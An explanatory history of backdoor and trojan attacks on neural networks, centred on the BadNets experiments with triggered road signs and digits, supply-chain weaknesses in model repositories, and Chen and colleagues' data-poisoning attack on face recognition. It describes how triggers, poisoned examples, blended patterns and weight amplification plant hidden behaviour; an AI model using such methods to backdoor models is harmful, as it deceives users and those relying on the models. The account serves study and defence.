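# How backdoor and trojan attacks became a category in machine-learning threat classifications

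## How attacks on machine learning were sorted before 2017

A backdoor attack on a machine-learning model plants hidden behaviour that appears only when an input meets a condition the attacker chose. A road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read ordinary stop signs correctly but read a stop sign with a yellow sticker, called the trigger, as a speed-limit sign. Most authors use "trojan" to mean the same thing. Research on these attacks grew quickly after *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that whoever trains or supplies a neural network can plant such behaviour in it.

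By 2017, security researchers had been sorting attacks on machine learning for about a decade, mostly with spam filters and intrusion detectors in mind. Backdoors fit awkwardly into their scheme, which had one category for attackers who corrupt training data and another for attackers who fool a finished model.

### Training and testing a classifier

Suppose a company wants software that sorts photographs of road signs into three classes: stop, speed limit and give way. It collects 10,000 photographs, and a person writes the correct class, called the label, beside each one. The software is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers, possibly millions of them, called parameters. The formula takes in the pixels of a photograph and calculates a score for each class, and the highest-scoring class is the answer. The general shape of the formula (how many layers of calculation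 it has and how large each one is) is called the architecture, and the customer usually fixes it in advance.

Training is the search for good parameter values. A training program repeatedly runs the network on, say, 9,000 of the photographs, measures with a "loss function" how far the answers are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total. If x is a photograph, z its label, F the network with parameters Θ, and L the loss function, then training looks for the Θ that minimises the sum of L(F(x), z) over all the training examples. Nobody writes down what a stop sign looks like, and whatever rule the network follows is spread across the parameters, so a person who opens the file sees only numbers.

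The company holds back the other 1,000 photographs as validation data and tests the trained network on them. If the network gets 960 right, its accuracy is 96%. Backdoor researchers call this figure clean accuracy because none of these photographs carries a trigger. They report it alongside the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the output the attacker wants. For example, an attacker might put yellow stickers on 200 photographs of stop signs. If the network classifies 190 of them as speed limit signs, the attack success rate is 95%. Both figures can be high at once because they come from different photographs, and a company with no stickered photographs can measure only clean accuracy.

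Training a network from scratch is expensive, so many users download a pretrained model, which somebody else has already trained, and fine-tune it by training it further on a new task. Gu and colleagues describe fine-tuning either by refining the existing weights or by replacing and retraining only the last few layers. The early layers of an image network often detect edges and simple shapes, which are useful for almost any picture. The company could therefore keep those layers and adapt its network to another country's signs in a few hours, but the adapted network would also keep anything else those layers contained.

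### Three axes

The older scheme began at the University of California, Berkeley. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) examined how an adversary might mislead an intrusion detector, a program that labels network traffic as normal or hostile. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) developed the scheme further and applied it to SpamBayes, a filter that learns from the words in a user's mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added a category for privacy. All three papers classify attacks along three axes.

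The influence axis sorts attacks by whether they alter training. A causative attack alters it by influencing the training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker only sends inputs to the trained classifier and may observe its outputs.

The second axis is the security property the attack violates. In an integrity violation, hostile input passes as harmless, which is a false negative. In an availability violation, the classifier makes so many errors, usually by blocking harmless input, that it becomes unusable. Huang and colleagues added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the learning system.

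The last axis, specificity, runs from targeted attacks, which concern one input or a handful, to indiscriminate attacks, which aim for any error from a broad class. The Berkeley group treated it as a spectrum. Splitting it in two and combining it with the other axes gives eight classes of attack, not counting privacy attacks. Barreno and colleagues illustrated the classes in 2010 with attacks on a spam filter. Each of the four kinds of attack below has a targeted and an indiscriminate form.

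| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Send harmless mail that resembles a planned spam, so that the filter learns to let the spam through | Send spam padded with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |
| Exploratory | Disguise a spam by obscuring its headers or swapping its telltale words | Forge the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox |

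The causative attack on integrity works because a simple filter counts words and ignores their order. Barreno and colleagues shuffle the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" into "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The second message is harmless advice, but a filter that trains on it as legitimate mail also learns to accept the sales pitch.

In these terms, poisoning is a causative attack, in which the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* uses the word within the same division between causative and exploratory attacks. Evasion is an exploratory attack on integrity, in which the attacker alters an input to fool a trained model without changing the model itself. Adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a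 network's answer, are a form of evasion. Most security research on deep learning before 2017 was about them.

Poisoning could be effective against the systems of the time. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on a detector that learned the normal pattern of traffic in a large network and raised an alarm when traffic departed from it. During the training week, the attacker added junk traffic along the route of a planned flood. When the junk increased average traffic by 10%, the share of floods that escaped detection rose from 3.67% to 28%.

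### The defender does the training

The Berkeley papers also modeled the contest between attacker and defender as a game, and its rules show the assumptions behind the scheme. In the version by Huang and colleagues, the defender moves first and picks a learning algorithm, H. The attacker then picks two procedures, one for tampering with the training data and one for tampering with the inputs at use. H runs on the training data and produces a classifier, f. Finally, f classifies the inputs at use, and its answers are checked against the true labels.

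In an exploratory attack, the attacker can tamper only with the inputs a model receives in use. In a causative attack, the attacker can also tamper with training and, as Huang and colleagues note, coordinate the two. Barreno and colleagues include an example in their survey, a 2006 attack on the virus detector Polygraph. The attackers put meaningless features into all the malicious samples that the detector trained on, so it learned to treat those features as necessary signs of a virus. They then triggered the error by leaving the features out of later viruses, so the signal was something missing rather than something added.

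The attacker in this game never runs the learning procedure H. The theory measured the attacker's strength by how much data he or she controls. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Kearns and Li that, in general, no learner can be relied on to reach an error rate of ε if an attacker has free control over at least ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples. For a target error of 10%, that is about 9% of the examples. Huang and colleagues mentioned insiders as a subject for future work, but they meant people who could alter the harmless part of the data, or webmail users who mislabel their own messages on purpose. They did not mention a firm that trains the classifier and delivers it.

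Gu and colleagues observed in 2017 that research on poisoning had typically let the attacker control a fixed share of the data, or some of the inputs to a continually updated model, but not the training algorithm. This was a sensible assumption for a spam filter, which takes little computation to train. Deep networks, however, could need weeks of computation on many processors, and their users had started to pay others to train them.

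### Where the words came from

"Backdoor" is an old term in computer security, where "trap door" was at first an alternative. The glossary in *The Rainbow Books*, a series of United States government computer security manuals, lists the two as synonyms for a hidden mechanism that lets someone past a system's protections.

Some of the best early examples of trap doors come from a 1974 US Air Force report on a security test of Multics, a time-sharing operating system. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints the report with a commentary. The testers altered one routine in the most privileged part of the system so that it checked 72 bits of memory next to its normal arguments. If those bits matched a secret key, the caller could read or write any word in that part of the system; otherwise the routine did its ordinary job. The key kept users from setting off the trap door by accident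 and quality testers from finding it, since a random guess had one chance in 2^72 of matching.

They also wanted to know whether a manufacturer would ship a trap door to its customers. They put a second one, deliberately left one instruction short of being harmful, into the development system at MIT. Honeywell, which made the computers, then delivered the trap door to an Air Force data centre in the Pentagon. It was discovered about a year after the 1974 report came out, when an audit at General Motors turned up an odd error message. The report had listed the production site, the distribution channel and the customer's own installation as places where someone could insert a trap door.

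In software, a "trojan horse" is a program that seems to do one thing but also does another that its user would not approve of. Geigel (2014) reviews several definitions in *Unsupervised Learning Trojan* and finds no agreement among them. Chip designers borrowed the word for malicious changes to circuits. According to *Hardware Trojan Horse Detection Using Gate-Level Characterization*, by Potkonjak, Nahapetian and colleagues, a hardware trojan alters what a chip does under conditions the attacker has defined, and it can come from an untrusted factory or from the design and testing tools.

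The words "backdoor" and "trojan" therefore came to machine learning associated with secret conditions and compromised suppliers, neither of which the Berkeley axes covered. The Multics trap doors had a secret condition, and one of them reached its victim through the normal supplier. In hardware security, the definition of a trojan includes such a condition, and the supplier is usually among the suspects.

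### Geigel's neural network trojan

Four years before BadNets, Geigel (2013) published a proof of concept called a "neural network Trojan". The attacker trains a network on ordinary data mixed with data that encodes a malicious payload. The network has to memorise the payload while still generalising from the ordinary data. When one specific entry arrives, modified code interprets the encoded data as the payload. Geigel tested the method on synthetic data and, according to the 2014 dissertation, on voting records from the US Congress. In these tests, the attacker controlled the software, the training and the testing, and could choose how to encode the data.

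It is fair to call Geigel's work a precursor. It has a secret trigger, a supplier who is the attacker, and trained weights as the hiding place. But the harm comes from a program that the modified code decodes and runs, so the weights would not cause that harm in unmodified software. Geigel did not show that a network's parameters alone could hold a hidden rule for misclassifying inputs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American research programme on the subject, credits BadNets with the first backdoor attacks in image classifiers, which is consistent with Geigel's work being a precursor.

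Geigel also had some trouble with the existing classification. The dissertation divides weaknesses in neural network implementations into those from the data, those from the algorithm's behaviour in training, and those in the surrounding program or hardware. It refers to the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues only for the data, and says that an attack using all three kinds of weakness can count as a trojan horse.

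### A triggered network on the old axes

Suppose the company with the road signs sends its photographs and chosen architecture to a training firm, and the firm sends back parameters with a backdoor in them. The network scores 96% on the validation data, so the company accepts it. Some months later, somebody triggers the backdoor by putting yellow stickers on stop signs.

This attack looks causative on the influence axis because the attacker shaped the training, but causative attacks are defined by influence over training data. A dishonest firm can poison the data, but Gu and colleagues point out that it can also change the learning algorithm's settings or set the parameters by hand. Setting parameters by hand need not involve any training data, yet it is hardly exploratory either, since an exploratory attacker leaves the classifier unchanged. The label also doesn't indicate who did the training.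 Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that if an attacker had arbitrary control of all the training data, it was hard to see how the classifier could learn anything useful. The training firm has that control and more, but it wants the classifier to learn its task well because the customer would otherwise reject it.

Of the security violations, integrity is the closest match for a backdoor. A backdoored spam filter would fit exactly, because any spam containing the secret phrase gets through. The fit is looser for road signs, because the 2010 paper analyzed only two classes, harmful and benign, and a stop sign misread as a speed limit sign is neither a false negative nor a false positive in that sense.

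The attack is hardest to classify by specificity. It is narrow in that the network still classifies ordinary photographs correctly, but broad in that it works on any stop sign with the sticker, including signs that nobody had photographed when the network was trained. The spectrum measures how many inputs go wrong, so the attack could be placed somewhere in the middle, but that placement would leave out what those inputs have in common, which is a mark that the attacker can add at will.

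Adding the mark is a second step, taken when the network is in use. The formal game can represent this step as the attacker's second tampering procedure, but the term "causative" does not distinguish attacks that include such a step from those that do not. In targeted poisoning, for example, an outsider might slip a few bad examples into the company's own collection so that the network misreads one particular, unaltered photograph of a stop sign. This attack needs no trigger and no action at use, and the company does the training itself. On the axes, it is causative, targeted and nearest to an integrity violation, and the firm's backdoor could easily receive the same three labels.

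The difference affects which defences work. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues listed regularization, a penalty on complicated rules that the trainer adds to the loss, as a defence against every kind of causative attack. A dishonest training firm can leave it out. Barreno and colleagues also suggested testing the trained system on known intrusions and close variants. The company with the road signs would find the backdoor this way only if somebody thought to test a stop sign with a yellow sticker.

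## BadNets: when the party that trains the model is the attacker

The dishonest training firm in the road-sign example is the attacker that Gu and colleagues described in August 2017. All three authors worked at New York University (NYU). They had noticed that customers were turning to cloud services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon because few businesses owned enough processors to train a large neural network. Demand was so high that two days before the 2017 submission deadline of NIPS, the largest conference in machine learning, the price of an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors rose to $144 an hour, the maximum possible.

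Dolan-Gavitt said in Quartz's *Researchers built an invisible back door to hack AI's decisions* that the growth of outsourcing "set off alarm bells". According to NYU's *Even Artificial Neural Networks Can Have Exploitable 'Backdoors'* (2017), he had the impression that nobody was thinking about the problem. BadNets does not cite Geigel's 2013 neural network trojan.

### The user, the trainer and the test

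In the threat model, a user chooses a network architecture and sends it to a trainer with the training data, and the trainer sends back the parameters. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so the user tests the network on a validation set withheld from the trainer and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a threshold, a*. The user might base a* on knowledge of the task, the accuracy of a simpler model trained in-house, or a service contract.

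Write Θ* for the parameters that honest training would produce and Θadv for the parameters that the attacker returns. Let A(Θ) be the validation accuracy of the network with parameters Θ, and let c(x, Θ) be the class to which that network assigns an input x. The attacker's first goal is to pass the user's test:

A(Θadv) ≥ a*

The other goal concerns triggered inputs. A predicate P, which is a function that answers yes or no, picks them out: P(x) = 1 if x contains the trigger, and P(x) = 0 otherwise. For every x with P(x) = 1, the attacker wants

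c(x, Θadv) = l(x) ≠ c(x, Θ*)

Here l(x) is the class the attacker assigns to x, which must differ from the honest network's output. For the road signs, P(x) = 1 whenever the photograph shows a stop sign with a yellow sticker, and l(x) is "speed limit". Gu and colleagues also allow an untargeted attack, in which any wrong class counts as success.

The definition covers what the delivered network does. Neither formula mentions training data, so the trainer can poison the data, change the settings or write the parameters by hand. The Berkeley papers had instead started with the part of the training data that an attacker could influence.

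The predicate can also stand for any property of an input, including a missing feature like the one in the Polygraph attack. It could even pick out one unaltered photograph, and the formulas would then describe targeted poisoning by a dishonest trainer. Only the word "trigger" and the examples rule out that reading, because in every example the attacker can add the property to an input at will.

An attacker who could choose the architecture could easily add a second network to detect the sticker and a final layer to overrule the sign classification when the sticker was present. But the user specifies the architecture and would notice these additions. The attacker must instead find parameters that make the original network both classify signs and change its answer when it detects the sticker. Before the BadNets experiments, it was not obvious that such parameters existed or that training could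 find them.

### Downloaded models

Gu and colleagues treat the downloaded model as a separate case. The user takes a pretrained model from an online repository, perhaps checks it on public validation data, and fine-tunes it on clean data for a new task. The attacker controls the original training but not the fine-tuning. To succeed, the attacker needs the fine-tuned network to score well on the user's validation set for the new task, but to give different outputs from a fine-tuned version of an honestly trained model whenever an input for that task contains the trigger.

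In the 2019 journal version, which has Kang Liu as a fourth author, Gu and colleagues add that the downloaded model must also do well on its original task, because the user can test it before adapting it. They treat outsourced training as a special case of the download attack, in which the new task is the same as the original and the user does no retraining.

That is mathematically right, but outsourcing training and downloading a model involve different kinds of trust. A customer who outsources training has chosen the trainer and probably has a contract. Someone who downloads a model may not know who trained it, or whether the file is still the one its author uploaded. The attacker may then be someone who replaced the original model but had no part in training it. Quartz described three ways a backdoored network could reach users: a cloud provider could sell it, a hacker could break into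 the provider's server and swap it in, or a hacker could post it online as open-source software.

### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The baseline network, trained without a backdoor, had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and two fully connected layers, which combine those patterns into an answer. It classified 99.5% of test images correctly. As triggers, Gu and colleagues tried a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom right corner. That corner is dark in all the original images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

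BadNets planted the backdoor by copying randomly chosen training images, adding the trigger to the copies, giving them the labels the attacker wanted, and training the network on the enlarged set. Sometimes getting the training error to settle also required changing the step size (how far each adjustment moves the parameters) and the batch size (the number of examples behind each adjustment). An outsider who could only add images to the training set could not have changed these settings.

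In one group of attacks, a single-pixel trigger made the network read one particular digit as another. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 possible pairs. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the honestly trained network. On triggered images, counting the attacker's label as correct, the error rate was at most 0.09%.

The "all-to-all" attack required more of the network. When the trigger was present, the network had to classify each digit as the next one up, a 3 as a 4 and a 4 as a 5. To do this, it still had to recognise the digit, because one fixed answer whenever it detected the pixel would not work.

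| Network and test images | Average error |
|---|---|
| Honest network, clean images | 0.50% |
| BadNet, clean images | 0.48% |
| BadNet, triggered images, scored against the attacker's labels | 0.56% |

The attack succeeded on more than 99% of images containing the trigger. On clean images, the BadNet happened to make about two fewer errors per 10,000 than the baseline network. A user validating it on ordinary digits would have no grounds for rejecting it.

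Gu and colleagues also varied the proportion of triggered images in the training data, using 10%, 33% and 50%. Larger proportions made the backdoor more reliable and slightly increased the error on clean images, but 10% was enough for the attack to work. A trainer can easily poison a tenth of the data, but this would be much harder for someone who has to sneak examples into another person's collection.

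"BadNets" reports that the first layer of the backdoored digit networks contained filters that appeared to respond only to the trigger. A standard digit network evidently had enough spare capacity to detect the trigger without any change to its architecture.

### Stop signs and stickers

The road-sign experiments were closer to a real application. Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a network that locates and classifies objects in a picture, and trained it on 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign. The researchers pasted them digitally onto training photographs and scaled them in proportion to the sign, but could not match the angle at which the sign faced the camera.

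The main attack aimed to make the network read any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign. The first four columns of percentages below give accuracy on clean photographs, and the last gives the attack success rate.

| Network | Stop | Speed limit | Warning | Average | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 89.7 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 90.0 | – |
| BadNet, yellow square | 87.8 | 82.9 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 90.3 |
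| BadNet, bomb | 88.4 | 76.3 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 94.2 |
| BadNet, flower | 89.9 | 84.7 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 93.7 |

The introduction to BadNets puts the loss of accuracy on clean images at less than 1%, with the yellow Post-it as its example. The loss is 0.7 percentage points for the yellow square and zero for the flower, but 2.9 points for the bomb. A user who had set the minimum accuracy a* at 88% would have rejected the bomb network.

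The averages also hide a weakness in the attack. All three BadNets were worse than the honestly trained network at recognising ordinary speed limit signs, by 5.4 points with the yellow square, 12 with the bomb and 3.6 with the flower. Speed limit was the class the attacker wanted the network to assign to stickered stop signs. The threat model assumes that the user checks only overall accuracy, but a user who compared each class with a trusted baseline might have become suspicious. The digit networks show that a backdoor doesn't have to cause this kind of loss.

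A variant of the attack trained the network to give any sign with a yellow square a random incorrect label, and accuracy on stickered signs fell to 1.3%. A network without the backdoor scored 82.0% on the same kind of picture and 90.0% on signs without stickers, so the sticker itself caused a small part of the drop and the backdoor caused the rest. Gu and colleagues call the backdoored network's loss of accuracy on clean photographs marginal, but at 3.6 points it was larger than in any of the stop-sign attacks.

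The researchers also tested the attack outdoors by photographing a stop sign near their office with an ordinary yellow Post-it note stuck to it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is little evidence of how often the attack would work from a moving car, in rain or at an angle, but it shows that a network that learned its trigger from digital pictures could respond to a real piece of paper.

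This time the first layer contained no obvious trigger filters, perhaps because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles. But in the last convolutional layer, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present. They used these neurons in their next experiment.

### From American signs to Swedish ones

To test the download scenario, Gu and colleagues imagined a user who takes the American network from a repository and adapts it to Swedish signs. The user keeps the convolutional layers, enlarges the output from three classes to five, and retrains all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish photographs. Other researchers had reported good results with this method, and popular tutorials recommended it.

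The neurons that detect the sticker are in the layers the user kept, and they still respond to it. Because none of the Swedish training pictures contains a sticker, the new layers don't learn to ignore that response.

| Network after retraining on Swedish signs | Clean images | Images with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| BadNet | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| BadNet with the trigger neurons amplified, k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |

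The plain backdoor survived but was weaker. Its accuracy on signs with stickers was 61.6%, 8.6 percentage points below that of the honestly trained network on the same images. On clean images it was slightly more accurate than the honestly trained network, so the user would have no reason to reject it.

Gu and colleagues then strengthened the attack by multiplying the incoming weights of the three groups of trigger neurons by a factor k before the user downloads the model. With k = 20, accuracy on stickered signs fell to 45.1%. BadNets states in its abstract that the backdoor persists through retraining and causes an average drop of 25% when the trigger is present. That figure comes from the amplified network (70.2 − 45.1 = 25.1). Neither the abstract nor the introduction mentions the amplification, so a reader could easily think the plain backdoor's effect is about three times its real size.

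Amplification also reduced accuracy on clean images more than the paper says. Gu and colleagues put the loss at 3% for k = 20, but by their own figures the amplified network is 4.4 points below the honestly trained network and 6.6 below the unamplified BadNet. Larger factors lowered clean-image accuracy further. At k = 100, it was only 59.4%, compared with 30.8% on images with the sticker.

The difference between the two versions matters for classification. The plain backdoor requires only false examples in the training data, and in that respect it is poisoning in the old sense. The amplified one requires someone to change the weights of the finished network. The best-known figure on whether backdoors survive fine-tuning therefore depends on a step that doesn't involve training data. Across their experiments, Gu and colleagues used every freedom in their threat model. They altered the data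 throughout, the training settings for some of the digit networks, and the weights for the amplified backdoor.

The Swedish attack reduced accuracy but did not let the attacker choose which wrong answer the model gave, and Gu and colleagues did not test what happens when the user also retrains the convolutional layers. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes a later attack that lets the attacker choose the answer. The attacker guesses a class that the victim is likely to add, such as a particular person's face, trains the original model to associate the trigger with that class, and then removes the class from the final layer. The backdoor stays dormant until a victim fine-tunes the model on a task that includes the missing class.

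### The Caffe Model Zoo

A backdoor that survives fine-tuning matters little if people seldom fine-tune other people's models, so Gu and colleagues looked at how common the practice was. They found that one paper on reusing the features of pretrained networks already had more than 1,300 citations. They then examined the Caffe Model Zoo, which they considered the most popular model repository. It held 39 models, mostly for image recognition, for users of the deep-learning framework Caffe.

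By analogy with physical products, *BadNets* (2017) calls the process by which users find, download and retrain trained models the "model supply chain". The phrase, which also appears in the paper's subtitle, was new to the debate over backdoors. This chain began with a finished model, but later authors extended it. *Sentry* (2025) defines the machine learning supply chain as everything from data collection through training and evaluation to deployment. An outsider who poisons a dataset therefore attacks the supply chain under the 2025 definition but not under the 2017 one.

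The zoo was a wiki page that anyone could edit. Each model on it typically had a link to a short GitHub page, called a gist, with the model's name, a download address and a SHA1 hash. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes, so a user could recalculate it after downloading to check that the file matched the one described in the gist. Caffe had a script that downloaded models and did this check automatically.

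An attacker could exploit this arrangement in several ways. The simplest was to edit the wiki, either by adding a backdoored model or by pointing an existing entry to a gist the attacker controlled. The hash would then match, because the attacker would have calculated it from the backdoored file. The attacker could also break into the server that held the parameters, or replace the file on its way to the user if the connection was unencrypted. In these cases the hash would not match, but only users who checked it would notice.

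Gu and colleagues found 22 gists without a hash. They also found that the hash for a popular model, Network in Network, did not match the posted file. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch.

In a footnote, they offered an innocent explanation for the mismatch. The gist's history showed that its author had changed the hash once, but neither hash matched the current file. They supposed that the author had updated the model again and forgotten to update the hash. The mismatch is therefore evidence that users did not check their downloads, but not that anyone had tampered with the model. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft classification of attacks, left out this explanation and presented the mismatch as a sign of tampering.

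The survey in the 2019 journal version suggests little had changed. The zoo had grown to 44 models, and 20 of its 27 gists had no hash. The Network in Network hash was still wrong, and the model now had 63 stars. Caffe's download script, the only safeguard that checked hashes automatically, failed on 22 of the 27 models with gists, so most users were probably downloading by hand. Keras, another popular framework, had a hash for every model in its library, but a bug prevented the download function from checking it. When Gu and colleagues replaced a hash with zeros, Keras loaded the model anyway. They reported the bug to the developers.

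A backdoored model in the zoo could also reach people who had never used Caffe. Programs existed to convert Caffe models for use in TensorFlow, Keras, Theano, MXNet, Apple's Core ML and Intel's neon, and a converted model would keep its backdoor.

### Signed models

Gu and colleagues recommended in 2017 that users get pretrained models from trusted sources over secure channels, and that repositories require digital signatures. A model's author signs it with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A signature is stronger than a hash on a wiki because someone who can edit the page can replace the hash, but can't produce the author's signature without the private key. Software distributors had used such methods for years.

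A signature identifies who vouched for a file, so it doesn't help when that person is the attacker. The dishonest firm in the outsourcing scenario could validly sign its own backdoored network. The journal version separates the problem of protecting models from trustworthy sources, where secure hosting and signatures can prevent attackers from replacing them, from the problem of using a model from an untrusted source, which calls for a method of finding or disabling backdoors. Gu and colleagues considered the second problem harder. In 2017 they could only suggest looking for parts of a network that never become active during validation. By 2019 researchers, including Gu's colleagues Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, had proposed defences, but some required the user to retrain the network and another needed examples of triggered inputs, which a victim would not normally have.

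The call for signatures took years to have an effect, and by then the repositories were much larger. Hugging Face, now the best known, held about two million models according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025), Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues argued that open models still carried serious supply-chain risks, some of which attackers had already exploited. They proposed that publishers sign models with Sigstore, a system designed for open-source software.

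The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, now has a specification for signing models. NVIDIA uses it for all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). Progress has been slower on the user's side, where operators who download models to run them still have to set up signature checks by hand, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). The Network in Network hash had gone unnoticed for much the same reason, since these safeguards only work if somebody checks them.

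### Adversarial examples and earlier poisoning

Gu and colleagues also had to explain how their attack differed from adversarial examples. A few weeks earlier, Evtimov and colleagues had released an attack that also used stickers to make a network misread stop signs. Nobody had tampered with that network, so the attacker had to search for a pattern that happened to fool it. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the sticker first and then trains the network to respond to it, so the sticker can be as ordinary as a Post-it note. Gu and colleagues described adversarial inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas an attacker deliberately adds a backdoor.

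BadNets also argues that backdoors would remain a problem even if adversarial examples were solved. A solution would stop a network from changing its answer because of alterations that shouldn't matter. But a network is meant to notice particular features of an image and treat that image differently. Inside the network, a rule that a stop sign with a yellow square is a speed limit sign looks much like any other rule it has learned. The argument is persuasive for a visible trigger like the Post-it, but weaker for a single bright pixel, since a network that ignored very small changes might ignore the pixel too.

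The comparison with poisoning was less straightforward, because Gu and colleagues used poisoning themselves and called it that. They considered the closest earlier work to be *AUROR*, by Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016), on collaborative learning. There, many users train on their own data and send only masked results to a central server, which combines them into one model. Shen and colleagues divided 60,000 MNIST digits among 30 simulated users and made some of the users malicious. Each malicious user copied the images of one digit, say 1, until they filled the user's whole share of 2,000 images, and labelled them all as another digit, say 3.

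Gu and colleagues cite the headline result, a 99% success rate with 10% of the data poisoned, but the detailed results are weaker. With 10% of users malicious, the attack worked 65% of the time on average across all pairs of digits, and the network classified a 4 as a 0 in only 3% of cases. The average rose to 96% when 30% of users were malicious.

Gu and colleagues thought a user would probably catch this attack, because the model would perform poorly on a validation set. The digit results support this. The model's accuracy was 86% without malicious users. When 10% of users were malicious, it fell by 9 points on average, with a range of 2 to 15 points depending on the pair of digits. A large loss is almost unavoidable with ten classes, since a network that misreads every 1 gets about a tenth of the test wrong. With more classes, overall accuracy is a weaker sign of an attack. Shen and colleagues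 also attacked a model that classified 43 kinds of German traffic sign. There, accuracy fell by only 2 points with 10% malicious users, although the attack succeeded less than a third of the time.

Even then, a user who checked each class would see the problem, because the misclassified images are ordinary photographs of one kind of sign, and any reasonable validation set contains some of them. Testing a backdoored network on ordinary photographs, however many, would not reveal how it classifies a sign with a yellow sticker. Gu and colleagues acknowledged that this advantage required an attacker with far more power than a few dishonest participants in a shared project.

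Gu and colleagues did not place BadNets on the Berkeley axes in 2017, but their 2019 version does, classing backdoors as causative attacks and adversarial examples as exploratory ones. To do this, they widened the definition of a causative attack, which Huang and colleagues had tied to influence over the data. In their wording, it is an attack in which the training data or the training process may be malicious. The new definition covers a dishonest trainer, but it also puts BadNets in the same category as the attack by Shen and colleagues. Gu and colleagues could then separate the two only by their goals, since a backdoor attacker wants the model to handle clean inputs correctly and an ordinary causative attacker wants it to make mistakes on them.

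The attacker's goal is the same whoever trains the model. Gu and colleagues planted most of their backdoors using only mislabelled pictures, and other researchers soon did the same without controlling the training.

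## Backdoors planted only through training data

In December 2017, four months after BadNets, Chen, Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that a few dozen false photographs in someone else's training set could be enough to plant a backdoor. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* describes their attack on face recognition, which some companies had begun to use in place of staff badges. The attacker wants the system to mistake a stranger for an employee who can enter most of the building.

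### A definition by goal

Chen and colleagues describe a backdoor attacker by three things. The target label, y, is the answer the attacker wants, such as "chief executive". The key, k, is a secret, such as a photograph or a pair of glasses. The function Σ turns the key into a set of inputs, so if the key is a pair of glasses, Σ(k) contains every picture of a face wearing them. If f(x) is the model's answer to an input x, the attacker wants

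Pr(f(x) = y) to be high (over 90%, for example) for x in Σ(k)

This probability is the attack success rate, and the attacker also wants clean accuracy to stay high.

The definition doesn't specify how the backdoor gets into the model. Chen and colleagues mention that an insider with access to the system could change its parameters or architecture directly. They chose to study poisoning the training data because it demands much less of the attacker, and they called a backdoor attack carried out this way a "backdoor poisoning attack".

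Their definition resembles the one in BadNets, with the key and Σ in the role of the predicate P, but it is narrower because it allows only one target label. It would exclude the "all-to-all" BadNet, which classified every digit as the next one up.

### An attacker who can only add examples

The attacker in this threat model does not know the architecture, the parameters or any of the existing training data, and can only add a small number of examples, with labels of their choosing, to a much larger training set. Chen and colleagues had in mind a dishonest member of the team that collects and labels the photographs, or an intruder who has compromised a team member. BadNets had assumed an attacker who controlled the whole training process.

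The experiments used about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. Chen and colleagues trained a nine-layer network called DeepID on them from scratch. Without poisoning, it identified 97.83% of test images correctly. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the network chose the target label with more than 85% confidence. They made the poisoned pictures from images kept out of the training set, so the simulated attacker never saw the victim's data but did have very similar pictures, which a real attacker might lack.

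The simplest key is a single input. Chen and colleagues took one photograph of Kevin Satterfield from the dataset and made five copies with slight random noise, changing each colour value by at most 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. They labelled the copies "Louisa Baileche" and added them to the training data. The trained network then identified the original photograph, and 20 new noisy copies of it, as Baileche. They repeated the experiment ten times, and the success rate was 100% each time. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%.

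Five examples in 600,000 is strikingly few, but the task was also small, because the network only had to memorise one picture well enough to recognise it through faint noise. Chen and colleagues describe the aim as getting Satterfield's photographs in general misidentified, but tests on noisy copies of one picture do not show whether a photograph of him taken on another day would also be identified as Baileche.

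### Patterns as keys

A pattern key works on many different inputs. In the version that Chen and colleagues call blended injection, the attacker mixes a pattern k into an ordinary image x:

Π(k, x) = α·k + (1 − α)·x

The blend ratio α sets how strongly the pattern shows. At α = 0 the image is unchanged, and at α = 1 only the pattern remains. The attacker can use a low ratio in the training examples to hide the pattern from anyone who inspects the data, then a higher one during the attack to make it more reliable. Chen and colleagues used a picture of Hello Kitty as the pattern. At a training ratio of 0.02, it changed no colour value by more than about 5 out of 255. After training on data that included 115 such examples, the network gave the target label to 83% of the faces blended with the picture at a ratio of 0.2.

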